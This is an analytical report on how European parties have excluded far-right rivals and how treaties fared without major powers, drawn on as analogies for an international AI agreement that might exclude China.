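In 1989 the leaders of the other Flemish parties agreed never to govern with Vlaams Blok, which wanted an independent Flanders and the removal of immigrants. The written agreement soon broke down, but the parties returned to it after Vlaams Blok's electoral breakthrough in 1991. In 2004 Belgian courts found that organisations linked to the party had broken the law against racism. The party refounded itself as Vlaams Belang with a programme that complied with the law, and the other parties continued to exclude it.

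Its vote share in Flemish parliament elections fell from 24% in 2004 to 6% in 2014, when many of its voters switched to the N-VA, a more moderate nationalist party, then recovered to 23% in 2024. The N-VA and Vlaams Belang then held 62 of the 124 seats, one short of a majority. A joint majority would have put much more pressure on the exclusion, but the N-VA governed with Christian Democrats and Socialists. The exclusion has already failed in some local governments. In 2024, Vlaams Belang's allies won an outright majority in the town of Ninove, and local parties in Ranst took Vlaams Belang into a coalition.

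French parties have relied on the electoral system as well as on refusing to form coalitions. Most parliamentary seats go to a second round, in which rivals can withdraw and ask their voters to support whoever is best placed to beat the National Front. In 2002 the party won 11% of the first-round vote and none of the 577 seats. In 2024 its successor, the National Rally, led the first round with its allies on 33%, but more than 200 other candidates withdrew, and it won about a quarter of the seats.

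This cooperation has weakened as the National Rally has grown and Marine Le Pen has softened its image. In 2022 President Macron's coalition endorsed left-wing candidates in only some of their races against the party, which won 89 seats, then its record. In 2024 Éric Ciotti, leader of the conservative Republicans, made an electoral pact with the National Rally, and most other Republican leaders disowned him.

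France's National Rally still had influence while it was kept out of office. After the 2024 election, Michel Barnier's minority government could survive only if either the left or the National Rally refrained from voting to remove it. After three months, the two voted together to remove it.

### Austria and the Netherlands

When Jörg Haider took over Austria's Freedom Party in 1986, the Social Democratic chancellor ended his party's coalition with it. For the next 13 years the Social Democrats governed with their main rival, the conservative People's Party, while the Freedom Party's vote nearly tripled.

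At Austria's 1999 election, the People's Party came third, 415 votes behind the Freedom Party. Its leader, Wolfgang Schüssel, could have remained a junior partner to the Social Democrats, but in February 2000 he formed a coalition with the Freedom Party and became chancellor. The president made both parties sign a declaration of democratic values, and other EU governments responded to the coalition with measures against Austria. At the 2002 election, the Freedom Party fell to 10% after quarrelling over its part in government, and the People's Party rose to 42%.

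Austria's People's Party and Freedom Party governed together again from 2017 to 2019. When the Freedom Party won the 2024 election, the People's Party refused to make the Freedom Party's leader, Herbert Kickl, chancellor, though the two parties were governing together in several states. Talks between the People's Party, the Social Democrats and the liberal NEOS collapsed in January 2025. The People's Party then negotiated with Kickl, but they couldn't agree on policy or on which party would get the interior ministry. The People's Party, the Social Democrats and NEOS resumed their talks and took office in March. The Freedom Party was therefore kept out as much because its negotiations with the People's Party failed as because other parties objected to it on principle.

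Geert Wilders's anti-Islam Party for Freedom first gained influence in the Netherlands without taking office. From 2010 it supported a minority cabinet of liberals and Christian Democrats in return for stricter immigration policy. The cabinet fell in 2012 after Wilders walked out of budget talks. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, then refused to govern with him again.

Rutte's successor as leader of the liberal VVD dropped that refusal in August 2023. Three months later Wilders's party came first with 23.5% of the vote, probably in part because a vote for it no longer looked wasted. Wilders's new partners wouldn't accept him as prime minister, so a senior civil servant, Dick Schoof, led the cabinet. Wilders pulled his party out in June 2025 in a dispute over asylum.

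After the election that October, the other large parties refused to work with Wilders again. The VVD's main objection was now that he was unreliable. In February 2026 the liberal D66, the Christian Democrats and the VVD formed a minority cabinet with 66 of the 150 seats. A party may eventually change the beliefs that led others to exclude it, but after breaking up a government it has to persuade them to trust it again.

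### Sweden's return to exclusion

The Sweden Democrats, a party with roots in the neo-Nazi movement, entered parliament in 2010. To keep them from deciding who governed, the other parties let minority governments pass budgets, and in 2019 two centre-right parties kept a Social Democratic prime minister in power. The Moderates, the main conservative party, began cooperating with the Sweden Democrats that year. In 2022 the Sweden Democrats won 20.5% of the vote and the Moderates 19.1%, but the Moderates' leader, Ulf Kristersson, became prime minister. The Sweden Democrats supported his cabinet without joining it, in exchange for a detailed agreement on migration and crime.

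Kristersson promised the Sweden Democrats ministries if he won the September 2026 election, as Cole (2026) reported in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*. His side lost by 173 seats to 176. With 94% of districts counted, the Sweden Democrats had 17.6% of the vote, down three points, according to IEP Berlin's *Wahlmonitor* (2026). This was their first decline since entering parliament, and IEP Berlin took it as a sign that voters tended to oppose having them in government.

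The winning side could not agree on a government either. Its leader, Magdalena Andersson, lost the vote to become prime minister by 99 to 248, and the Riksdag's *Nej till Magdalena Andersson (S) som statsminister* (2026) records that no member of the other three parties on her side voted for her. One of them, the Centre Party, had only 25 seats, but neither side had a majority without it. At the end of November the Centre Party joined Kristersson. Its leader called the new coalition the party's "third choice", according to Xinhua's *Swedish parliament re-elects Kristersson as PM* (2026).

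The political scientist Johannes Lindvall said in ABC News' *Sweden's parliament hands Kristersson a new term* (2026) that the Centre Party changed sides because it would not accept the Left Party's demands and because the Sweden Democrats had stopped insisting on a place in government. Kristersson, who remained prime minister, had been ready to end the Sweden Democrats' exclusion from government, but the small Centre Party restored it.

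The new cabinet still depends on the Sweden Democrats, the party it leaves out. The four governing parties have 136 of the 349 seats, and a Swedish prime minister can take office unless at least 175 members vote no. Riksdag's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026) gives 158 votes against, with 61 Sweden Democrats abstaining. If those 61 had voted no, Kristersson would have lost with 219 votes against him. Seven Centre Party members voted against the coalition their party was joining, and two abstained.

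### Germany's firewall

Germany's other parties have refused to form coalitions with the Alternative for Germany (AfD) since its founding in 2013, an exclusion Germans call the firewall. A 2018 resolution of the Christian Democrats (CDU) forbids coalitions and similar cooperation with either the AfD or the Left, a party partly descended from East Germany's ruling Communists. After the 2025 federal election, the CDU, its Bavarian ally and the AfD together had a majority, with 360 of the 630 seats, but Friedrich Merz of the CDU formed a government with the Social Democrats.

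In February 2020 AfD and CDU members of Thuringia's state parliament helped elect a liberal, Thomas Kemmerich, as premier. The ballot was secret, but the AfD's own candidate got no votes, so it was clear that the party had backed Kemmerich. He announced his resignation within days, and the CDU's national leader, who had failed to control the party's Thuringian branch, soon gave up the leadership. In January 2025, before Merz became chancellor, his non-binding motion on migration passed by 348 votes to 345 with the AfD's help. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, but Merz still won the election a few weeks later.

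Cooperation in local councils attracted less attention. Researchers at the Berlin Social Science Center examined 2,348 AfD motions in eastern councils between 2019 and 2024 and found that about a fifth won at least one vote from another party. These motions were more often about transport, sport or the budget than about asylum.

Two eastern German states voted in September 2026 and then went in opposite directions. In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the AfD came first, and the CDU dropped out of a German state parliament for the first time (ntv's *AfD in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern vor SPD*, 2026). The Social Democrats, the Left and the Greens agreed on a coalition (Heute's *Einigung auf Rot-Rot-Grün in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern*, 2026), and on 16 November parliament re-elected the Social Democratic premier, Manuela Schwesig (Abendzeitung's *Landtag bestätigt Schwesig als Ministerpräsidentin in MV*, 2026).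 The three parties were used to working together in other states and didn't need the CDU.

In Saxony-Anhalt, the AfD won 43.8% of the vote and 39 of the 83 seats. The other five parties together won 44, and a majority required 42.

| Party | Seats | Seats left to the other four without it |
|---|---|---|
| CDU | 15 | 29 |
| Social Democrats | 8 | 36 |
| Greens | 8 | 36 |
| The Left | 8 | 36 |
| BSW | 5 | 39 |

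Excluding the AfD from a majority therefore gave each of the other parties a veto. The CDU's own resolution was an obstacle to a coalition with the Left. The BSW, which combines left-wing economics with opposition to immigration, rejected the firewall, and its founder, Sahra Wagenknecht, called it idiocy. In the parliament elected in 2021, the CDU could form a majority with two moderate partners, but five years later excluding the AfD required the BSW's consent.

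On 8 December 2026 the parliament elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund as premier, the first from a far-right party to lead a German state since the Second World War. Siegmund fell one vote short in the first round and got 44 votes in the second, so at least five members of other parties must have voted for him, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The CDU's candidate had the backing of the Social Democrats and Greens. The three parties have 31 seats but she got only 25 votes, so at least six of their members did not support her. Those six may not have voted for Siegmund, because five members abstained and the Left's candidate got nine votes, one more than the Left has seats. Siegmund's extra votes could all have come from the BSW.

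Nobody can punish the defectors without knowing who they are. Inquisitr's *AfD's Ulrich Siegmund wins Saxony-Anhalt premiership with 44 votes* (2026) reported that Sven Schulze, the outgoing CDU premier, accused some members of hiding behind the secret ballot. In Thuringia, the vote totals had made it clear which parties were responsible, and their leaders faced consequences. Secret cheating on an AI pause poses a similar problem, because the other members may learn that someone has broken the agreement without being able to prove who.

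Siegmund's government has no majority, so it will need votes from other parties to pass laws. Each of those parties must decide whether the firewall still applies to ordinary bills.

### The European Parliament

In the European Parliament, Vlaams Belang, the National Rally, the Freedom Party and Wilders's party belong to a group called Patriots for Europe, and the AfD belongs to a smaller group further right. After the 2024 election, the mainstream groups denied both of them committee chairs and vice-presidencies.

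The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) has 188 of the European Parliament's 720 seats and can form a majority with either the Socialists and liberals or the three groups to its right. At the start of the term, the first combination had 401 seats and the second had 375. In September 2024 the EPP voted with the three groups to its right to recognise Edmundo González as Venezuela's president-elect. That resolution had no legal force, but the EPP used the same majority to weaken rules on companies' environmental and human rights duties in November 2025 and to tighten asylum law in February 2026.

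The EPP has not needed a coalition agreement with the far right to pass laws with its votes. Having this option also makes the EPP less dependent on the Socialists, who know it can pass a law without them. An exclusion that keeps the far right out of offices but lets the EPP vote with it therefore suits the EPP, the largest mainstream group, which has little reason to end the exclusion or enforce it more strictly.

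### Who breaks an exclusion, and why

Some exclusions end because the excluded party changes. The Italian Communists gave up their name and most of their doctrine. Estonia's Centre Party, which other parties distrusted for its ties to Russia, replaced its leader, Edgar Savisaar, in November 2016 and was heading the government within weeks. Neither party had recently grown. Change isn't always enough. Vlaams Belang adopted a new programme but stayed excluded, perhaps because the other parties believed it had changed only what the courts required.

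Austria in 2000 and Saxony-Anhalt in 2026 are the clearest cases where a party's exclusion ended because the party grew. Austria's Freedom Party had become more popular without becoming much more moderate, and the domestic intelligence agency still classifies the AfD's branch in Saxony-Anhalt as right-wing extremist. The evidence from Sweden and the Netherlands is mixed. The Sweden Democrats had expelled some extremists and dropped their demand to leave the EU, but they had also become too large for the right to win without them. Wilders shelved some of his anti-Islam proposals, though the VVD had stopped ruling him out before his party's rise.

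Even a growing party can be kept out of government unless it wins a majority or another party lets it in. The party that lets it in is usually a centre-right one that would otherwise go into opposition or serve under a rival. Schüssel's party had as many seats as the Freedom Party in 1999, and Kristersson's had fewer than the Sweden Democrats in 2022, yet both men became head of government. The excluded party could offer them the top job because no one else would work with it. It demands more once it is the larger party and wants that job for itself, as Kickl did. For a coalition that shuts China out of AI cooperation, the members to watch would be those that could gain the most from a separate deal.

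### The arguments for and against

Supporters of exclusion argue that a party hostile to democracy can do lasting damage once it controls the police, schools or courts, even if it gained power legally. They have Germany's history in mind. Before the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, the Left's candidate, Eva von Angern, told members to consider what "threats this society will face" under right-wing extremists, according to RTL Today's *Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). Siegmund has promised citizen patrols to support the police and school history lessons that give less attention to the Nazi era. Supporters also say that mainstream parties make extreme views respectable by governing with those who hold them. They can cite French-speaking Belgium, where broadcasters also refuse far-right politicians live airtime and no far-right party has grown as Vlaams Belang has in Flanders. But French-speaking Belgium also lacks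 a strong nationalist movement, so exclusion may not be the main reason the far right has not grown there.

Opponents say that excluding a party treats millions of votes as if they didn't count. A steelworker at an AfD rally told AFP, in a report carried by RTL Today, that the candidate with the most votes should become premier, "just as democracy is supposed to work". In a parliamentary system, a majority may form a government without the largest party, but the steelworker's objection is harder to dismiss when that party has 44% of the vote and a majority without it would need all five other parties. Opponents also argue that coalitions of very different parties achieve little and make the excluded party look like the only real opposition. Some CDU politicians think the firewall lets the AfD play the victim and avoid responsibility.

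Governing hurt some of these parties. The Freedom Party lost almost two-thirds of its vote share after less than three years in office, and Wilders's party lost more than a quarter of its share after eleven months. Yet the Freedom Party won the 2024 election after two spells in government. After Siegmund's election, Merz offered reassurance by pointing to other safeguards, saying that "democracy has not been voted out" and that institutions remain vigilant. Germany's president reminded Siegmund that the federal authorities would make sure Saxony-Anhalt's government respected the constitution.

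## What studies of excluded parties found, and how far it applies to states

Supporters and opponents of exclusion disagree partly about facts. Opponents say exclusion brings a party more votes and keeps it extreme, while supporters say it keeps the party small. Political scientists have tested these claims since the 2000s, mostly on anti-immigration parties in Western Europe. Only a few dozen such parties exist, so the studies often cover the same ones.

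### Does exclusion cost a party votes?

On its own, exclusion seems to have no consistent effect on votes. In *Being intolerant of the intolerant* (2009), van Spanje and van der Brug combined expert judgements of how other parties treated eleven anti-immigration parties with voter surveys from four points in time. They estimated that exclusion had helped Belgium's Vlaams Blok and would have helped Italy's Northern League, which had been in government, but would have hurt the Danish Progress Party. It made hardly any difference for the other eight parties.

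The effect of exclusion on a party's vote depended on how hard it was to enter parliament and how much opposition parties could influence policy. *Pariah parties*, van Spanje's thesis, argues that exclusion usually makes a party less able to affect policy, so voters leave it. But where the opposition has real influence in parliament, an anti-immigration party with seats can still get results, so exclusion doesn't reduce its vote.

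Exclusion may work better when other parties also adopt the excluded party's main policy. Van Spanje and de Graaf (2018), in *How established parties reduce other parties' electoral support*, analysed 296 election results of 28 parties between 1944 and 2011. They counted a party as excluded if its largest established competitor systematically ruled out all cooperation with it. Copying a party's policy reduced its support only if the party was excluded. This may be because voters who want the policy can then get it from a party with a chance of governing.

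In 2011 Teun Pauwels gave a similar explanation for the decline of Vlaams Belang (formerly Vlaams Blok). He argued that two competitors had taken over issues that once belonged to it alone, and that after so long in opposition it was starting to look irrelevant. However, the party later recovered while still excluded.

*Strategic Isolation* (Friedel, Frisch and Hagist, 2025) notes that other research contradicts the finding about copying. Werner Krause and colleagues studied 108 elections between 1976 and 2017 and found no evidence that moving towards the radical right's positions reduced its vote.

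Friedel and colleagues argue that exclusion works at first and then backfires. Their 133 observations come from elections in Austria, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden between 1945 and 2025, with parties placed on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). When other parties excluded a far-right party, the middle of the governing coalition was 0.13 further left. For each percentage point of distance between the middle of the coalition and the middle of parliament, the seat share of the opposition on the other side was 1.3 percentage points higher after the next election.

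Much of that second result may be arithmetic. If the leftmost 60 members of a 100-seat parliament govern, the government's midpoint is at seat 30, which is 20 seats from the middle of parliament, and the opposition has 40 seats to its right. If only the leftmost 50 govern, the midpoint is 25 seats from the middle, and the opposition has 50 seats. The opposition is two seats larger for each extra seat of distance, even if no voter switches party. Friedel and colleagues' regression doesn't control for the seats the opposition already had. It also counts every opposition party on that side, so it can't show how much the excluded party gained.

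An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers control what people see. Van Spanje and Weber (2019), in *Does ostracism affect party support?*, ran one in a survey of a representative Dutch sample. They expected exclusion to reduce a party's support if the party would have had a large effect on policy in government, and to increase it if voting for the party in opposition sent a strong signal. The results confirmed that exclusion can have either effect. The experiment measured survey answers rather than votes, but its findings fit the mixed results from real elections better than a general rule that exclusion helps or hurts.

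### Does it keep a party extreme?

In 2007 van Spanje and van der Brug compared ten anti-immigration parties at several points in time. Parties that others treated normally had become more moderate, while those that others shunned had stayed extreme. Most of the evidence came from where voters placed the parties on a left-right scale. Experts' placements gave a similar result, with the shunned parties about one point further right on a scale of roughly ten points.

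In *Pariahs or partners?*, Akkerman and Rooduijn (2015) looked at the parties' own positions on immigration and integration and found that excluded parties had changed little. Parties that could hope for office hadn't moderated either, and after the turn of the century they became just as radical as the excluded ones.

Both findings could be right. A party that governs with conservatives may look more moderate to voters without changing its immigration policy. *Mainstream partisans' affective response to (non) cooperation with populist radical right parties* supports the idea that cooperation affects a party's reputation. Its main analysis uses surveys of about 20,500 people in 13 countries. Supporters of mainstream parties disliked a radical right party more when other parties excluded it. When it joined a government, its partners' supporters and left-wing voters disliked it less. But parties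 may have excluded it because voters disliked it.

Akkerman and Rooduijn's study is the more relevant one for AI, where a state's actions matter more than its image. It gives little reason to expect that admitting a state to an agreement would change its aims. An agreement could still limit the state's actions, as a coalition agreement limits a party that hasn't changed its programme.

### What happens when the party is let in

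Most small parties lose votes after entering government. Across 219 elections in 28 European countries, junior coalition partners lost an average of 17% of their vote at the next election, according to Good Authority's *Across Europe, coalition governments are hurting political parties that join them*, so a party with 12% would fall to about 10%. Riera and Pastor (2022), in *Cordons sanitaires or tainted coalitions?*, found that populist parties lost about four percentage points more than other junior partners. The extra loss was greater if the party was ideologically extreme, if the coalition had a majority, or if the partners rarely quarrelled. A party that argues with its partners can perhaps still present itself as an outsider.

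Including populist parties also makes governments less stable. Sophie Suda and colleagues at the University of Basel studied 368 cabinets in 26 countries between 1990 and 2021. As Imboden (2025) reports in *Increased risk*, cabinets with populist parties were 60% to 65% more likely to end early. The researchers found that the way these parties operate mattered more than their radical policies, which they had expected to be the cause. A small group around the leader usually makes the decisions, and it dislikes compromise.

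Keeping a party out slows the formation of a government. *Populist radical parties, pariahs, and coalition bargaining delays* (Bäck, Debus and Imre, 2024) covers 121 government formations in the German states between 1990 and 2021. The more seats radical parties had, the longer it took to form a government. Talks that included a party others had ruled out during the campaign were severely delayed.

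An excluded party can delay the formation of a government when it is pivotal, meaning that its seats could decide whether a coalition has a majority. *Putting on the Brakes*, by Klüver, Spoon and Valentim, examined 190 government formations in 22 countries and found that radical right parties caused delays only in this situation. Their entry into parliament made no difference by itself.

These delays may have a benefit. The Loop's *Coalition bargaining failures lead to more productive cabinets* argues that failed talks can settle questions that partners would otherwise dispute in office. Its example is Austria after the 2024 election, where each round of talks influenced what the eventual government did.

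### Parties exclude the ones they can do without

These comparisons share a weakness because parties don't choose whom to exclude at random. Van Spanje (2010), in *Parties beyond the Pale*, argued that parties tend to exclude a rival when they don't need it, especially if they can convince voters that its ideas are unacceptable. In a study of 31 anti-immigration parties, size and ideology were major factors in whether a party was excluded.

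Comparing excluded parties with other parties often means comparing small, extreme parties with larger, more moderate ones. If the excluded parties are still the more extreme ones ten years later, exclusion may not have contributed to the difference.

Timing can also mislead researchers. In Austria and Sweden, other parties stopped excluding a party after it had grown. If researchers count only the parties that are still excluded, they will overstate how well exclusion worked, because they will miss some parties that grew until others gave up on excluding them. A party also tends to enter government after an unusually good election, so it would probably have lost some votes at the next one even in opposition.

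Klüver and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing parties that narrowly entered parliament with parties that narrowly missed, which should otherwise be similar. This comparison isn't possible for AI powers because there are only two. The United States is also most likely to exclude the power it already sees as its main rival, so if China races harder after being excluded, exclusion may not be the reason.

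### Fourteen governments against Austria

In 2000, the 14 other EU members tried to enforce a cordon sanitaire against Austria's Freedom Party. On 31 January, while the Freedom Party was negotiating with the People's Party, the Portuguese Presidency of the EU (2000) announced that if the two parties governed together, the 14 would have no official bilateral contacts at political level with the new government, would not support Austrian candidates for posts in international organisations, and would receive Austrian ambassadors only at a technical level.

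The coalition took office four days later, and the 14 governments carried out their threat. The measures were mild, and Austria kept its seat and its vote in the EU. But the measures had no obvious end. The governments had objected to the Freedom Party being in the cabinet before the cabinet had done anything, so the coalition could satisfy them only by breaking up.

In the summer, to find a way out of the dispute, the 14 agreed that three experts would assess Austria's commitment to European values and the nature of the Freedom Party. The experts were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, the German lawyer Jochen Frowein, and Marcelino Oreja, a former Spanish foreign minister. Their *Report on the Austrian Government's commitment to the common European values* (Ahtisaari, Frowein and Oreja, 2001) is dated 8 September 2000. As CBS News reported, they concluded that Austria respected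 those values, including the rights of minorities and refugees. They said the measures were counterproductive and had stirred up nationalist feelings, mainly because Austrians saw them as directed against the whole country.

The 14 lifted the measures on 12 September, after just over seven months. In a statement printed in Agence Europe's *Lifting of sanctions against Vienna raises generally positive reaction, but also criticisms* (2000), they insisted that the measures had been useful and that the Freedom Party was still a serious concern. Belgium's foreign minister, Louis Michel, said that without them the party's entry into government would have been whitewashed. Chancellor Schüssel called the decision a great success for Austria. Statewatch objected in *Austria* that reports by Amnesty International contradicted the experts' praise for the country's record.

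The measures clearly failed to prevent or break up the coalition. It's harder to say whether they changed how it governed. Such close scrutiny may have made the government more careful, but the declaration the president had required could have had the same effect.

Merlingen, Mudde and Sedelmeier (2001), in *The Right and the Righteous?*, asked whether the 14 EU states that sanctioned Austria were defending shared European norms or, as the Austrian government said, pursuing party interests at home. In Belgium and France, where governments faced strong far-right parties of their own, both were reasons to support the sanctions.

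The episode made governments wary of trying again. Frans Timmermans, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said in 2015 that the measures had completely backfired and that member states had been reluctant to criticise one another since. When the same two Austrian parties formed another coalition in 2017, the other governments took no similar measures. A rule allowing governments to punish a neighbour for its choice of coalition could also be used against them later.

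### What may carry over to AI

Klüver and colleagues' finding about pivotal parties seems likely to apply to states. If so, excluding a state would delay negotiations only if the others can't achieve their aim without it. Sharing incident reports doesn't require any particular state, but a pause requires both the United States and China.

Exclusion also makes a coalition more dependent on any member it can't replace, as happened with the small BSW party in Saxony-Anhalt. The Netherlands and Taiwan could ask for more in return for their cooperation if a coalition relied on withholding chips from China.

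States would probably be tempted to defect too. Van Spanje's explanation implies that an exclusion is easy to keep while the outsider is small, because the members give up little. As the outsider grows, some member can gain more by dealing with it. Schüssel became chancellor by dealing with an excluded party, though he then faced seven months of cold receptions abroad. A state might be tempted by Chinese investment, AI models or customers.

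However, a rival's growth can also hold a coalition together, because allies may cooperate more closely as the rival becomes more threatening. A state that relies on American military protection also risks far more by defecting than Schüssel did. The states most likely to defect would be those that trade heavily with China and feel safe from it.

Whether the outsider can end its own exclusion also matters. Estonia's Centre Party ended its exclusion by changing its leader. Vlaams Belang changed its programme but remained excluded, so it had little reason to change further. The 14 governments had set no condition that Austria's cabinet could meet without falling, so they needed three experts to help them back down.

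An AI coalition could exclude China until it accepts inspections of its largest data centres, or because it is not a democracy. Chinese leaders could at least consider accepting inspections, but they would regard exclusion for not being a democracy as permanent, and would then have no reason to restrain their AI programme in order to join. Making membership conditional on inspections works only if the coalition would admit China once it accepted them, which may be hard to believe if members also benefit commercially from keeping China out.

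### Where the comparison fails

A cordon sanitaire, in which parties refuse to govern with another party, achieves its main purpose once they form a government without it, but a state excluded from an AI agreement can still build a dangerous system. The best evidence that exclusion works, such as the four decades in which Italy's Communists held no ministry, therefore doesn't show whether excluding a state would make AI safer.

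Most of the studies measure votes, which have no close equivalent among states. Exclusion can strengthen a party by making voters sympathise with it or feel cheated. University of Vienna's *When populists win but are excluded from power* notes that shutting out populists who have won an election can make their supporters more dissatisfied with democracy. Sympathy from foreigners doesn't increase China's computing power. If exclusion strengthened China, it would do so in other ways, for example if Chinese leaders responded by spending more on their own chips. We can't estimate the size of that effect from the party studies.

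The nationalist feelings in Austria are a closer parallel for China, since a government under pressure from abroad can gain support at home. But Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, as Austrians could two years later.

States have no majority rule, so unlike political parties, they don't know exactly how many partners they need or when an exclusion has failed. Membership and exclusion are also harder to tell apart among states, because a state can trade chips with an outsider, share research with it, or do neither, and still remain in the coalition.

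Finally, parties have had decades to find out whether exclusion works, and could see the results in elections every few years. Chinese laboratories are only months behind, so an AI coalition might have to choose its approach without such evidence.

### Predictions that survive

A commitment that needs both the United States and China will probably take much longer to negotiate than one that doesn't, regardless of how many smaller states stay away. This is the best-supported prediction because Klüver and colleagues' evidence covers many countries and the reasoning doesn't depend on voters. The prediction would look wrong if the two powers quickly agreed on a pause while easier measures stalled.

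If a coalition excludes China, the exclusion will probably weaken through limited deals before any member proposes letting China in. Exclusion weakened this way in German local councils and the European Parliament. Among states, the early signs would be exemptions, separate research agreements and loosely enforced controls.

Excluding China is more likely to change its behaviour if China could end the exclusion by meeting a specific condition. There is less evidence for this claim, which rests on a handful of parties and one diplomatic episode. It also assumes that China would want to join, and a country that expects to win the AI race may not.

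## Treaties that a major power refused

Treaties are a better guide than parliaments to what a state outside an AI agreement might do, because treaties don't bind states that don't join. The Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mine Ban Treaty each took effect without at least one major power, and their results were very different.

### Montreal: the holdouts came in

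The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect in January 1989, after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. China and India, which used little of these chemicals but expected to make many refrigerators, stayed out.

Members stopped buying the chemicals from outsiders in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. The OECD describes this use of trade restrictions as novel. Members made most of the world's CFCs, so an outsider could lose its suppliers as well as its customers. Taiwan could not join because most governments don't recognise it as a state. It phased out CFCs anyway, partly because it feared the trade limits.

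Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for those countries' switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 the treaty had universal ratification, according to the WTO.

Treaty models predict that rich countries will each try to leave such payments to the others, but here the rich countries had a lot to gain. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country made the agreed cuts, making them would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers.

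Members of the Montreal Protocol that fell behind had to explain themselves to a committee, which David Victor found had played a central role in handling individual cases. Russia missed its 1996 deadline, received foreign money on condition that it followed a new timetable, and stopped making CFCs in 2000. In 2018, scientists sampling the air found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports that reviews prompted by the case found a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. Illegal producers had gone unnoticed for years, and AI inspectors will not be able to detect violations by sampling the air.

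Even so, the world now uses about 99% less of the original chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the planet to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

### Kyoto: members complied and emissions rose

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level for 2008–2012. Under its minimum participation rule, the treaty needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including developed countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

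The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the countries that ratified it included industrialized countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had 36% of those emissions. Bill Clinton's administration signed the treaty, but the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any deal that set no emissions limits for developing countries, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The remaining countries had 64%, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Before ratifying in 2004, Russia secured almost double its original allowance for carbon absorbed by forests, and European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

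American companies faced no penalty for their government's refusal and competed with firms whose governments had accepted limits. Canada joined, but by 2011 its emissions were nearly a fifth above the 1990 level, while its target was 6% below it. The treaty required countries that missed their targets to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could apply the penalty.

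Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period had met their targets, though nine had to buy credits to do so. The collapse of Soviet-era industry had made the targets very easy to meet for much of eastern Europe. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly because of countries that had no target.

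### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: late entrants and an exit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to have one. The others promise not to acquire any and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the armed states will work towards disarmament. The treaty could not take effect without the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

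France and China had also tested nuclear weapons before the treaty's cutoff, but they didn't join until 1992. Their absence did less damage than one might expect, because the treaty would have let them keep their weapons. France said from the start that it would act as if it were a member. China denounced the treaty, and American officials concluded that China helped Pakistan design a bomb in the 1980s.

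India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have both tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely thought to have them. India lost access to most foreign nuclear fuel and equipment for decades, but in 2008 the supplier countries made an exception for it, largely because the United States urged them to. The exception showed other holdouts that the penalty might not last if they became important enough.

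North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The following year it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that the one remaining day would now run, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem, but the other members could not agree on measures that would stop a government willing to bear isolation. In Iraq the weakness was detection, since the country stayed in the treaty while hiding a weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

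Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't account for the whole difference, since American alliances also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less need for a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these influences in 2016 and found that treaty members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for their reasons for joining.

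### The Mine Ban Treaty: influence without the great powers

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other unexploded weapons fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

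Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the Mine Ban Treaty also changed the behavior of countries that did not join, including the United States. Abramson (2026) recounts in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that American forces used antipersonnel mines only once after 1999, in Afghanistan in 2002, and that the country made no new ones and paid more than any other for mine clearance. Stigma was probably not the only reason, since an army with precision weapons may have had little need for mines. The restraint was also easy to undo. The Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on their use with a memo.

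Russia has laid mines throughout its invasion of Ukraine. In response, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. They had joined between 2003 and 2012, when an invasion seemed unlikely. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Ukraine could not legally leave during a war, so it declared the treaty suspended, which the other members said the treaty does not allow. A commentary on ReliefWeb argues that the withdrawals displayed resolve more than they strengthened anyone's defences. But Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again, which suggests that their armies expect to use them.

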